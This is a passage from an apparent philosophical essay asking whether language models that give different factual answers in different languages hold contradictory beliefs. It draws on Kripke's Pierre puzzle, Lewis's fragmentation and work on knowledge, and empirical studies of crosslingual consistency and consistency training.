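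If LLaMA2 failed to connect the Chinese name for Canada with the English one, then according to this reply it would not be contradicting itself, because it would have one way of thinking of Canada that goes with Ottawa and another that goes with Toronto. If it does connect the names, having two ways of thinking of Canada doesn't remove the contradiction.

### A world that fits everything Pierre believes

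Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts that Pierre has both beliefs and that he is not inconsistent. He concludes that there must be something wrong with the following simple analysis:

1. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" attributes to him a belief in the proposition that the sentence "London is pretty" expresses.
2. That proposition is true in exactly those possible worlds where London is pretty.
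3. Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no possible world where all of them are true.

No city can be both pretty and not pretty, so on this analysis Pierre's beliefs are inconsistent. Lewis thinks the mistake is in the first step. He describes a world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French called it "Londres". Meanwhile, the real London decayed into slums. Pierre heard about the beautified Bristol but moved to London, and everything seemed to him just as it does in our world. If he learned that he lived in that world, the only thing that might surprise him is that he had been right about everything.

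So Pierre's beliefs can all be true together. But in that world London is ugly, so Pierre doesn't believe the proposition that London is pretty. His belief is about whatever city plays, for him, the role of the place he heard about in France. Lewis doesn't say how we should analyse belief reports instead.

We can use Lewis's method to test a model by looking for a possible world that fits all its answers. If the model doesn't connect the two names for Canada, we can imagine a world with two countries, one governed from Ottawa and the other from Toronto. If it does connect them, and takes a country to have only one capital, no world will fit. Lewis described his own beliefs about Princeton as inconsistent in this way, since he knew he was thinking of one street and one railway. His compartments are therefore meant for the second case, and his reply to Kripke for the first.

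### Marcus on assent and belief

Ruth Barcan Marcus questioned disquotation. As Olsson explains, Marcus held that nobody can believe something impossible, so sincere assent to a sentence amounts to belief only when the sentence describes something possible. Pierre would accept "Londres is pretty and London is not", but on her view he doesn't believe it, because it describes something impossible.

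Olsson objects that this leaves much of the puzzle in place. London could be pretty or not pretty, so each of Pierre's beliefs could be true on its own, but he still has two beliefs that can't both be true. Olsson suggests a stricter condition, that there must be a possible world where everything a person believes is true. Marcus seems not to have wanted this condition. According to Richard's *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (2013), she allowed beliefs that are impossible together, but no single belief that is impossible by itself.

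Marcus's condition allows us to say that LLaMA2 believes each of its answers, because Canada could have made Toronto its capital. It rules out only the claim that the model believes the two combined, and Lewis's compartments have the same consequence. On Olsson's stricter condition, the model can't believe both, but the condition doesn't determine which answer to discount.

Her account of belief is more useful here than her claim that no one can believe something impossible. As Richard describes her account, a belief is a disposition to act in ways that would be appropriate if a certain state of affairs obtained, given what one wants and needs. Assent is then only one sign of belief, as it is on Schwitzgebel's account.

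*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we aren't justified in attributing either belief to Pierre. The same view is hard to accept about a model that always names Ottawa when asked in English and draws the right conclusions from it.

### Does the model link the two names?

Pierre's excuse depends on his not knowing that Londres is London. We can test whether a model knows that two names match by asking it to translate them. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 open-weight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using multilingual facts that Wang and colleagues had collected. For each fact and each pair of languages, they asked the model to translate the subject (such as "France") and the answer ("Paris") in both directions. They also asked it the factual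 question in each language.

Models gave the right answer in both languages more often for language pairs in which they translated the subjects better. The correlation was above 0.7 in every model. For individual facts, Liu and colleagues found that models answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time when none of the four translations of the names was right.

So a model that can't link the names rarely gets the fact right in both languages, but most failures have some other cause. The last column of this table is calculated from the published counts by treating every case without a link as a failure, so it gives the lowest possible share of failures with another cause.

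| Model | Right in both languages | At least one name translated | Failures in which the model had translated a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 64% | almost 100% | at least 99% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% | 99% | at least 99% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 52% | 98% | at least 96% |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 24% | 88% | at least 85% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 12% | 59% | at least 54% |

Missing links could account for nearly half of the failures in the smallest version of OLMo, which learned mainly from English text, but for very few in the multilingual models. The test is lenient, though, because it counts a fact about France as aligned if the model can translate "Paris" in one direction, even if it doesn't recognize the foreign name for France. The failures also include facts that a model got wrong in both languages.

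Liu and colleagues also tried the equivalent of telling Pierre that Londres is London, by putting the English name in brackets after the name in the question. The overlap between languages rose from 0.74 to 0.82 in the Llama model and from 0.39 to 0.55 in the larger OLMo. Pierre would see the conflict at once if he learned that he lived in Londres, but most of the disagreement in these models remained. Linking the names may not explain all of the improvement, because an English word could also help the model recall what it learned in English.

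A model's ability to translate a name on request doesn't show that it connects the two names when it answers a question. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested this more directly. They took unfinished English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. If a model treats the two names alike, it should continue both sentences in the same way. They compared the model's five most probable continuations of each sentence, using a version of the RankC score.

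The continuations agreed less when the inserted name came from a language unlike English. Script made the most difference in two of the three types of model tested, including the Llama models. In the larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, agreement recovered from the middle layers onwards but hit a bottleneck at the last layer. That fits the evidence for conversion failure, although here the answer was always supposed to be in English.

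Training models to match words across languages, or on text that switches between languages, raised agreement considerably. Training them to follow instructions in many languages helped much less. This suggests that models need training examples that put names together to link them well, much as Pierre needs someone to tell him that Londres is London. But the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, and some of the disagreement may come from the strangeness of the prompt, since people rarely put a single Tamil name in the middle of English text.

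The link may be missing more often for obscure names, such as the festival "Rock Basement", which appeared as "Rock Cellar" in one of the Chinese questions that Piratla and colleagues examined. A model that answers correctly about "Rock Basement" but wrongly about "Rock Cellar" is in Pierre's position, or close to it. It may not think there are two festivals, as Pierre thinks there are two cities, but it has no reason to treat the two names as referring to the same festival.

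"Ottawa" appeared in LLaMA2's middle layers, so the model had connected the Chinese name for Canada with the right city before it answered. LLaMA2 is therefore not in Pierre's position on the capital of Canada.

### Bilingual people who do know that the names match

Most bilingual people know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, but psychologists have found that what they recall can still depend on the language they are using. In 2000, Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser reported interviews with Russian–English bilinguals who had moved to the United States. Participants recalled more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking part when interviewed in English. The language of the interview and the language of the words used to prompt memories each had an effect.

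In 2007, Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya found a similar effect for general knowledge. They asked Mandarin–English bilinguals to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. The participants were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty in English and a statue of Mao in Mandarin. A 2006 experiment by Marian and Caitlin Fausey is closer to the tests of language models. Spanish–English bilinguals learned facts from subjects such as history and chemistry, and remembered them more accurately and more quickly when tested in the language of the lesson.

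These studies make it less strange that a model could have a fact but fail to recall it in another language. They don't show people believing two contradictory answers, because both statues fit the description, and someone who remembers more of Moscow in Russian doesn't deny in English that they lived there. The studies also share an author, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be. Similar behaviour also doesn't show similar causes. A bilingual person who struggles to recall something can notice the difficulty and try the other language, whereas the models in the layer-by-layer experiments had to answer immediately.

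With these human cases for comparison, we can sort divergent answers by what the model does with the names:

| What the model does | Closest human case | Do the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't link the names, and answers correctly when it gets the original one | Pierre | Not from the model's point of view |
| It links the names but can't recall the fact in one language | A bilingual person tested in the wrong language | No, if it says that it doesn't know or is only guessing |
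| It links the names and has the right answer, but writes a wrong one | A slip of the tongue | Only in what it writes |
| It links the names, gives opposite answers firmly and reasons from each | Lewis in Princeton | Yes, if one believer gives both answers |

### Is there one believer?

Pierre has one body and one life, so the man who speaks French is clearly the man who speaks English. With a language model, several things might be the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates, and much of its discussion starts from the work of the philosopher David Chalmers.

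The obvious candidate for the believer is the model itself, defined by its weights. On this view, LLaMA2 gives both answers, and it contradicts itself if both express beliefs. But Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from Chalmers. First, a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical object that could exist without anyone running it. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits everything it does.

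The hardware doesn't seem to be what we are talking to either. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on many users' conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. He calls its states "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss them without first deciding whether the model has a genuine mind.

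Beckmann and Butlin also favour the single conversation over the weights and the hardware, partly because of how models process text. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can use at every later token. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 8 sets of connections in each of 80 layers link each token to all earlier ones, so the 101st token has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to the tokens before it. These connections can carry something like a plan. When Claude wrote a couplet, a representation of the word "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line, and the line ended with that word. Nothing comparable connects two separate conversations, unless the software copies information from one to the other.

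Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about conversations in which the company switches to a different model partway through. Chalmers thinks the thread and the believer both continue. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over, because the new model can't use the old one's stored numbers and has to process the text again.

Suppose that LLaMA2 answers "Ottawa" in an English conversation *e* and "Toronto" in a Chinese conversation *c*, and that each answer expresses a belief. If the believer is the conversation, then *e* believes that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and *c* believes that Toronto is. They disagree, like two people who have read different books, but there is no contradiction because no single believer holds both beliefs. Nearly all the measurements of divergence put the questions in separate requests. On this view, they measure how often believers with the same weights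 disagree, which need not mean that any of them is inconsistent.

A persona is a character with fairly stable beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. Beckmann and Butlin argue that we should also take seriously two views on which the believer depends partly on the persona. One view ties the believer to the conversation, and the other ties it to the model. If the same assistant appears in every conversation with a model and counts as one believer, its English and Chinese answers can contradict each other after all.

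The conflicting beliefs could belong to different believers if each language brought out a different persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments that place 275 personas in a space according to the internal states each one produces in a model. In one Gemma model, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation. Researchers could check whether the default assistant has the same position in this space in English and in Chinese. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a model's internal signal for whether a statement is true depends on the persona, so a probe might give different readings in two languages because the persona changed.

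If we count a new believer whenever a model's answer changes, no believer will ever contradict itself, and consistency becomes too easy to achieve. Goldstein and Lederman, whose view Beckmann and Butlin discuss, require that a fairly simple set of beliefs predict each believer's behaviour, and that we not divide the system too finely. A conversation is a better candidate for a believer than an arbitrary part of the system, because its later states depend on its earlier ones.

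On a dispositional account, a single conversation can still contain the conflict. Suppose a conversation has not yet mentioned Canada, and the model would answer "Ottawa" if the user asked for the capital in English but "Toronto" if the user asked in Chinese. The model in that conversation has both dispositions before anyone asks, so it could be in between believing and not believing that Ottawa is the capital. Researchers can test for both dispositions by copying the conversation at that point and asking the question in a different language in each copy.

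Asking both questions in the same conversation is a different test, because the first answer stays in the text. If the model answers "Ottawa" in English, it may just translate that answer when the question comes in Chinese. If it answers "Toronto" even with "Ottawa" in the text, the conflict is within one conversation, and it remains whether we attribute beliefs to the weights or to the conversation.

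## Which account fits the evidence best?

A single model could fit all three accounts at once, even though separate compartments, limited access and in-between belief sound like rival theories. Suppose LLaMA2 had learned "Ottawa" in one place and "Toronto" in another, used "Ottawa" only in English and "Toronto" only in Chinese, and drew conclusions from each. It would have two compartments. An access table would list when it used each answer. And Schwitzgebel could still say that it was in between believing and not believing that Ottawa is the capital.

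### Do the accounts compete?

The philosophers don't treat their views as sharply distinct. Elga and Rayo use Schwitzgebel's criterion to get from an access table to a belief, and they include Juliet, the racially biased professor from his work, among their examples of a divided mind. They also think that Frege's idea of two ways of thinking about one thing could serve the same purpose as an access table, if suitably spelled out. Egan notes that very many of the same questions arise for Schwitzgebel's account as for a fragmented one.

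Egan takes up an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin that helps to separate the accounts. If an ordinary believer steers by one map, a fragmented believer has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times. We can ask several things about such an atlas:

- **Storage.** Does the model have separate pages for English and Chinese, or one page that it can't always read? Bendaña and Mandelbaum's version of the compartment account is about this.
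- **Use.** Which information guides the model in which situation? An access table tells us this and leaves storage open.
- **The word "believes".** Given the whole atlas, should we say that the model believes Ottawa is the capital? Schwitzgebel's account is about this.

Two disagreements remain. One is whether "Toronto" is stored information or a guess that fills a gap, which experiments can help to settle. The other is whether to say that a divided model believes both things or that it is in between. No experiment will settle that, because two people could agree on everything the model does and still choose different words.

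### What each account predicts

The accounts are easiest to tell apart when something brings the two languages together. The table shows what to expect from a model that answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese. The last column shows only how each result would change the description of the model, because the in-between account describes a pattern of behaviour without explaining it.

| Test | Separate compartments | One body of information, limited access | In-between belief |
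|---|---|---|---|
| The model translates the question before answering | The answer follows the language it translates into, even when that makes a right answer wrong | Translating into English brings out "Ottawa"; translating into Chinese rarely brings out "Toronto" | Each success counts towards belief |
| It sees both its answers in one conversation | It has support for both, and may keep either | It recognizes "Ottawa" and drops the guess | Wavering would confirm the description |
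| It must use the fact in a further inference | In Chinese it reasons from "Toronto" | In Chinese it hesitates or fails, until a cue brings out "Ottawa" | Some inferences come out right and others wrong |
| Researchers train it to be consistent without giving it new facts | One stored answer has to displace the other | Right answers spread, even to subjects outside the training | The description moves towards plain belief or plain lack of it |

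### Translating the question first

Both compartments and limited access predict that translating a Chinese question into English will help, so success alone doesn't favour either. The details are more informative. Diskind and colleagues report accuracy for each language on general facts, all of which appear in Wikipedia in the language of the question:

| Language of the question | Immediate answer | Reasoning in the same language | Translating into English first |
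|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 37.3% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% |
| Bengali | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.2% |

With Chinese questions, nearly all of the improvement came from letting the models reason, and reasoning in Chinese was enough. If the Chinese compartment lacked these facts, reasoning in Chinese couldn't have produced them unless it somehow gave access to the English compartment. With Bengali questions, reasoning in Bengali made almost no difference, and the improvement came from using English. So "limited access" covers at least two situations, since the model sometimes needs time to reason and sometimes needs another language.

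Models don't recall everything best in English, however. *When Language Shapes Thought* reports that almost all the models tested answered Chinese and Korean questions better in the original than in English translation. Llama 3 models did better with the original questions even though they usually replied to them in English. The language of the question therefore seems to affect what a model recalls, whatever language it answers in.

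Diskind and colleagues also had models answer each question 13 times, each time through a different language. At least one answer was right for 86.3% of the questions. Some of these successes must be luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to be right. But when all 13 attempts were in the language of the question, at least one was right for only 76.1%. The ten-point difference is good evidence that different languages give access to different facts.

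When a model went through several languages within one response, its answer stayed the same in 99% of cases after the first switch. If the model had two firmly held, conflicting stores, it should have reversed its answer more often. However, it could see what it had already written and may have just translated it. A stronger test would reverse the usual direction by asking in English for the capital of Canada and telling the model to translate the question into Chinese before working out the answer. Only the compartment account predicts that a model that knows the right answer in English will now say "Toronto".

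### Showing the model its own contradiction

Egan calls the repair of inconsistent beliefs "defragmentation". He thinks a good way to do it is to compare the evidence for each belief and drop the one with less support, and a terrible one is to accept the contradiction and infer everything from it.

There is little evidence on how models respond when their answers are challenged. Copilot conceded when Mizumoto and colleagues confronted it with its answers about "knows how to", but Gemini sometimes defended its answers and tried to explain why the cases differed. Its explanations were mixed, though defending the answers is reasonable if the phrase differs in meaning between the languages. A chatbot that concedes may only be agreeing with the user.

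In a fairer test, researchers would show a model "Ottawa" and "Toronto" in a new conversation, without saying where the answers came from, and ask which is right. They would do this in both languages, with the answers in both orders. If the model chose "Ottawa" every time, the result would be like Lucille recognizing "Gretl". If it chose "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese, seeing both answers would not have been enough for it to reconcile them.

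In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar, large experiment in which the conflicting statements came from Wikipedia articles instead of the model. Their benchmark, WALDO, has about 12,000 question-answer pairs. Each model received two articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and then a question in one of the two languages. The facts dated from after the model's training, and the model had failed to answer without the articles, so it probably had to rely on them.

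In one condition, the English article lacked the fact. For example, a Korean article might give the date when a bridge opened, while the English article doesn't mention it. To answer an English question about the date, a model only has to read the Korean article. GPT-5.5 and four other commercial models did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English.

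In the other condition, the researchers altered the English article so that it gave a different date, name or number. Now the language of the question made a large difference to every model. On average, models gave the original answer 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the language of the original article than when asked in English. When the researchers instead kept the original fact in the English article and altered the other one, GPT-5.5 gave the original answer 76.5% of the time in English and 20.4% of the time in the other language. So the models tended to believe, or at least repeat, whichever article matched the language of the question, and weren't just trusting one language's Wikipedia more.

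This result suggests an explanation of divergent answers that none of the three accounts quite captures. The models had both articles in the prompt, and the better ones could clearly use an article in another language when it alone had the answer. When the articles disagreed, the language of the question acted as a tie-breaker. If models treat their training text in the same way, a model could have learned both "Ottawa" and "Toronto", be able to access both in either language, and pick the one more common in text like the question. That is closer to what Manev called a selection problem than to separate stores or blocked access.

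Ki and colleagues didn't test stored beliefs, so this remains a conjecture. A model can also repeat a document without believing it, and someone who asks in Korean may want to know what Korean sources say. The language of the sources can also influence the answer. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) finds that sources in languages with a lot of training text, such as English, Chinese and Japanese, tend to be harder to override. In reasoning tasks, models could favor evidence in such a language over a misleading source, even when the question was in the misleading source's language.

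### Training for consistency

If the right answer is already in the model, training that only rewards agreement between languages should make the model more accurate. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, tested this with a method called direct consistency optimization, or DCO. It uses translated questions and lists of possible answers, without marking which answer is right. The model is trained towards a compromise between its own preferences in the two languages. For a question in Chinese, the target is

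probability of an answer ∝ (its probability in Chinese) × (its probability in English)^*β*,

where researchers set *β* to decide how much the English answer counts. A matching formula with its own *β* applies to English.

Suppose *β* is 1 in both directions and "Ottawa" and "Toronto" are the only options. The table shows what the model's target would be in each language.

| "Ottawa" in English | "Ottawa" in Chinese | Target for "Ottawa" |
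|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 93% |
| 90% | 40% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

If a model weakly prefers "Toronto" in one language and firmly prefers "Ottawa" in another, "Ottawa" prevails, but two equally firm answers cancel out and leave the model with no view. DCO should therefore correct weakly held errors but not resolve contradictions between firm answers, unless researchers give one language more weight.

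Liu and colleagues trained models on a set of factual associations, such as capitals, to match English with one other language at a time. For the largest model in each family, accuracy outside English rose by 12 to 18 points and RankC by 12 to 17 on a scale of 100. Accuracy in English also rose, by 1 to 8 points, so the models' English answers gained from the other languages.

After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, one Qwen model improved in other subjects. In anatomy, its RankC score rose by about 11 points and its accuracy outside English by 3.8 points. In college mathematics, its accuracy rose by 12.4 points. Economics questions don't teach anatomy, so this is evidence that the model had limited access to facts it already held, rather than lacking them. The model may have learned something simpler, though, such as how to handle multiple-choice questions in other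 languages.

Liu and colleagues think the method works because the model usually gives wrong answers with low confidence. In the same Qwen model, the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, was 0.98 for questions it got wrong and 0.41 for those it got right. This agrees with what Piratla and colleagues found by sampling and suggests that firmly held false answers are a minority.

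von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared DCO with other methods on a larger scale. They built a set of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each with a multiple-choice question in 12 languages, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2, which learned mainly from English, and the multilingual Qwen 2.5. Their own method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question in all 12 languages and earns a point for each right answer, plus an extra point if all 12 are right. It loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options.

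This reward depends on the right answers, so the training could teach the models new facts as well as consistency. To guard against that, von Rad and colleagues also tested the models on a separate set of facts, after removing any that overlapped with the training. In this test the models had to produce the answers themselves, in seven languages from the training and ten others.

| Test | OLMo before | Change with DCO | Change with reward method | Qwen before | Change with DCO | Change with reward method |
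|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, right in all 12 languages | 1.7% | +4.7 | +0.2 | 5.3% | +6.5 | +2.4 |
| Own answers, trained languages | 24.6% | +6.3 | +8.4 | 47.7% | −0.6 | +9.4 |
| Own answers, other languages | 13.3% | +4.0 | +5.9 | 35.8% | +0.1 | +8.2 |

DCO more than doubled the share of facts that Qwen got right in every language when it could choose from a list, but didn't improve its ability to produce answers itself. Evidently, a model can learn to choose the same option across languages without becoming better at recalling the fact. The reward method did improve recall, even in languages left out of its training, which suggests that it made facts accessible through a route that several languages share.

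The layer analysis gives this some support. In one Spanish example, OLMo showed a conversion failure before training, with the English word "London" ranking high in the later layers while the Spanish "Londres" stayed low. After training, the Spanish name rose earlier and overtook the English one. A Chinese example changed in a similar way.

Von Rad and colleagues found that most of the overall improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers, the word "what" or mixtures of languages. Among the other errors, OLMo often answered correctly but in English when the question was in Latin script, and tended to give a wrong fact in the right language when the question was in another script. The trained model also had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English and 36% fewer that responded mainly to Bengali. It may have come to rely more on English, but the researchers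 didn't switch these neurons off to test whether they affected its answers.

The training results support the limited-access account for a fair number of facts, but they provide little evidence about firm contradictions. To study these, before training starts, researchers would have to identify the facts on which a model gives firm but conflicting answers in the two languages, and then track those facts separately.

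### One degree of belief or several?

The test of further inference has the least evidence. Wang, Lu and Ahmad and their colleagues asked models to state facts or judge statements, not to make decisions or draw conclusions that depend on them. The method in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) could fill this gap, although its prompts are in English.

They ask whether a single hidden number can predict many different things a model does. In one of their three settings, a model reads a patient's profile and responds to 16 prompts. One asks for the probability that the patient has kidney disease, and two more ask for a rating of how likely it is. The other 13 ask for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at given odds. Let *z*, between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief that this patient is ill. The chance that the model says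 yes to decision *j* is then given by

logit(chance of yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The number *α*ⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and *β*ⱼ, which must be positive, how closely the decision depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimate *α* and *β* from most of the patients. For a new patient, they infer *z* from some of the responses and use it to predict the others.

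They did this with nine models and 500 cases in each setting. The other settings were a game in which players try to identify a werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the method put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

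A capable model's bets, decisions and stated probabilities are consistent with one another, which supports the unified model of belief, at least within one language. But the weights don't entirely fix the belief. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, around half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning they had started from. That fits the view that beliefs belong partly to a single conversation.

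The same method could show whether a model has one degree of belief per fact or one for each language. What follows is a proposal, since Smolin and Wilder didn't vary the language. Researchers would write 16 prompts about each of several hundred facts, including decisions that depend on them, and give every prompt in English and Chinese. They would then compare two equations for prompt *j* in language *ℓ* about fact *f*:

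- One value per fact: logit(chance of yes) = *α*ⱼℓ + *β*ⱼℓ × logit(*z*_f)
- One value per fact and language: logit(chance of yes) = *α*ⱼℓ + *β*ⱼℓ × logit(*z*_fℓ)

*α* and *β* can differ between languages in both equations, so a habit of saying "true" in Chinese or a general weakness in Chinese would not look like a difference in belief. Suppose the model has a single value, *z* = 0.9, for "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". If *α* is 0 in both languages and *β* is 1 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, that one value explains why the model accepts the statement 90% of the time in English and about 60% of the time in Chinese.

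A single value of *z* for each fact can't explain a model that accepts most true statements in Chinese but nearly always rejects the one about Ottawa. Since *β* is positive, if the model believes a fact strongly in English, it should also accept that fact more often than others in Chinese. Changing *α* wouldn't help, because the same *α* applies to every fact. Explaining a firm contradiction about Ottawa would therefore require two values of *z*.

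With 500 facts and 12 languages, the second equation has 6,000 adjustable values instead of 500. Researchers should therefore compare the equations, like the rows of an access table, by how well they predict held-out responses. They could also try one value per fact and script, which Bandarkar and colleagues' results make plausible. The outcome could easily be mixed, with one value enough for most facts and a minority needing two. That minority would be the best place to look for compartments, although needing two values would show only that different information guides the model in each language, not where that information is stored.

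### Which account suits which case?

Divergent answers have several causes, so one account needn't fit every case. For each kind of case, the table gives the most plausible answers to the questions about storage, use and the word "believes".

| Case | What the model has stored | When it can use the right answer | Does it believe the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion failure | The right answer | Whenever it doesn't have to write it in the weaker language | Yes, if it reasons correctly from it in both languages |
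| Recall failure | Often the right answer, sometimes nothing | After a cue, time to reason or a change of language | In between, if the failure affects much of what it does |
| Stable opposite answers | Perhaps both answers | In one language | In between |
| Unstable answers | Often weak or partial information | Some of the time | In between if it is firm in one language, otherwise merely unsure |

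Limited access best explains conversion failure. The strongest rival explanation is that a compartment of Chinese beliefs takes over in the last layers. But the repairs that recovered right answers were the same for every question, and each false belief in a compartment would need its own correction. The rival explanation would be more plausible if "Toronto" also affected the model's answers to yes-or-no questions in Chinese.

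Recall failure is compatible with both the limited-access account and the compartment account. Limited access explains it better when the model can recall the fact while still working in the same language, as Diskind and colleagues' models often did when they reasoned in Chinese. The compartment account explains it at least as well when nothing in that language gets the model to recall the fact, which may be true of many of the invented facts that models learned in only one language.

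The compartment account is most convincing when a model gives stable, opposite answers in different languages. A model that only lacked access to "Ottawa" would be guessing when it said "Toronto", and it should stop guessing when wrong answers are penalized heavily enough. The WALDO results suggest a more serious rival explanation, that the model has both answers available and uses a tie-breaker to choose between them. To test this, researchers could ask in Chinese whether any sources name a different capital, and which one. The model could name Ottawa if both answers were available, but not if its Chinese compartment contained only Toronto. If the compartment account were right, we could follow Lewis and say that the model believes both answers, but "in between" is less misleading, provided we add which answer it gives in which language.

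Unstable answers don't require compartments. If a model asked in Chinese for Canada's capital answers "Toronto" four times out of ten and "Ottawa" the rest, attributing a separate Chinese belief to it would mistake noise for an opinion. If its English answers vary just as much, it is unsure, and an ordinary unified account with one degree of confidence describes it well. If it always answers "Ottawa" in English, no single degree of confidence fits, and the in-between account gives the best answer to whether it believes that Ottawa is the capital. An access table with a lower probability in the Chinese row is a good alternative and better predicts how often the model will be right, but it doesn't settle whether 60% in Chinese and near certainty in English amount to a belief.

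## Does the model know the fact?

A model may believe in English that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and in Chinese that Toronto is. It can't know that Toronto is the capital, because nobody can know a falsehood. Whether it knows that Ottawa is the capital depends on how it acquired that belief and perhaps on what it says in other languages.

### What knowledge adds to belief

A belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, uses the example of a clock that stopped at 4:39. Someone who looks at it at 4:39 forms a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time, because the clock would have shown the same thing at 4:22. Similarly, a model that answered "1992" to every Hindi question about when an organisation began would always be right about Kreeda Bharti, but only by luck. Asking it about other organisations would reveal this, but repeating the question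 wouldn't.

Lewis rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that justification turns a true belief into knowledge. You have an excellent reason to think your lottery ticket will lose, but you don't know that it will, however many tickets there are. You can also still know something after forgetting your reasons for it. On Lewis's definition, a subject knows a proposition if the subject's evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that we, the people discussing the subject, are properly ignoring. We may never ignore what is actually the case, so a subject can know only truths. We also may not ignore a possibility that clearly resembles the actual one. For example, if someone happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock, we may not ignore the possibility that they looked at it at another time.

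To apply this definition to a language model, we have to decide what its evidence is. For Lewis, evidence consists of perceptual experience and memory, and the nearest thing a model has to memory is the information stored in its weights during training. If we accept that as evidence, a model that learned "Ottawa" from reliable text could know the capital of Canada. A model that assumes every country's largest city is its capital would correctly answer "Paris" for France, but it wouldn't know that Paris is the capital, since the same assumption leads to "Toronto" for Canada.

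Even if users can learn a fact from a model, the model may not know it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

### When one compartment knows

If the model has separate compartments, we need a rule for getting from what each compartment knows to what the model knows. Lewis describes two philosophers on a bushwalk who discuss far-fetched ways they might be wrong about everything. He thinks that paying attention to such possibilities destroys knowledge, yet the philosophers plainly know where they are going. He explains that the compartment in charge of talking loses its knowledge while the one in charge of navigating keeps it. Lewis says that what the whole person knows is not "an altogether felicitous question", but he suggests that a subject knows something if any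 one compartment knows it.

By this rule, a model knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada if its English compartment knows it, whatever its Chinese compartment contains. Knowing it in one language out of fifty would be enough. A lucky guess doesn't count, because the compartment has to know the fact and not merely be right about it. But researchers see only answers, and if they count a right answer in any language as knowledge, they will also count lucky guesses.

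Suppose a model has no information about some fact. In each of eight languages, it picks one of ten candidate answers at random and then gives that answer every time. The chance that it is right in at least one language is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Sampling more answers in that language wouldn't reveal that the model had guessed, because it would repeat the same answer. The chance that it is right in five or more of the eight languages is only about one in 2,300. Agreement on the correct answer across languages is therefore good evidence against luck, provided that no shared bias leads the model to the same guess in all of them.

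Spectre (2018) argues in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that Lewis's rule conflicts with the rest of his theory. The navigating compartment knows that the philosopher is out walking, which implies that the philosopher isn't a brain in a vat. The rule implies that the whole philosopher knows this too, even while seriously considering the possibility of being a brain in a vat. But according to Lewis's theory, considering that possibility destroys this knowledge.

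The same problem would arise for a model. Suppose a user gives it persuasive but misleading evidence in English that Canada has moved its capital, and the model says it is no longer sure which city is the capital. If its French compartment were unaffected, Lewis's rule would imply that the model still knew the capital.

Requiring most compartments to know leads to a similar problem, according to Spectre. He also considers saying that a subject knows things relative to each compartment, and knows without qualification only what every compartment knows. He rejects this, partly because people rarely qualify claims about knowledge in this way, though they do say "as a judge, I think". It would also give up Lewis's aim of allowing one subject to know two things without knowing their conjunction. Spectre prefers to drop Lewis's treatment of knowledge as truth in every relevant possibility, and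 to adopt weaker principles about which consequences of their knowledge people also know. The objection that people rarely qualify knowledge by compartment seems less serious for models, since "when asked in English" is a natural qualification and easy to check.

### "Knows it when asked in English"

An access table has separate rows for English and Chinese questions, so we could use it to make this kind of qualified claim and say that the model knows the capital when asked in English. A critic might reply that this only reports a test score in grander words.

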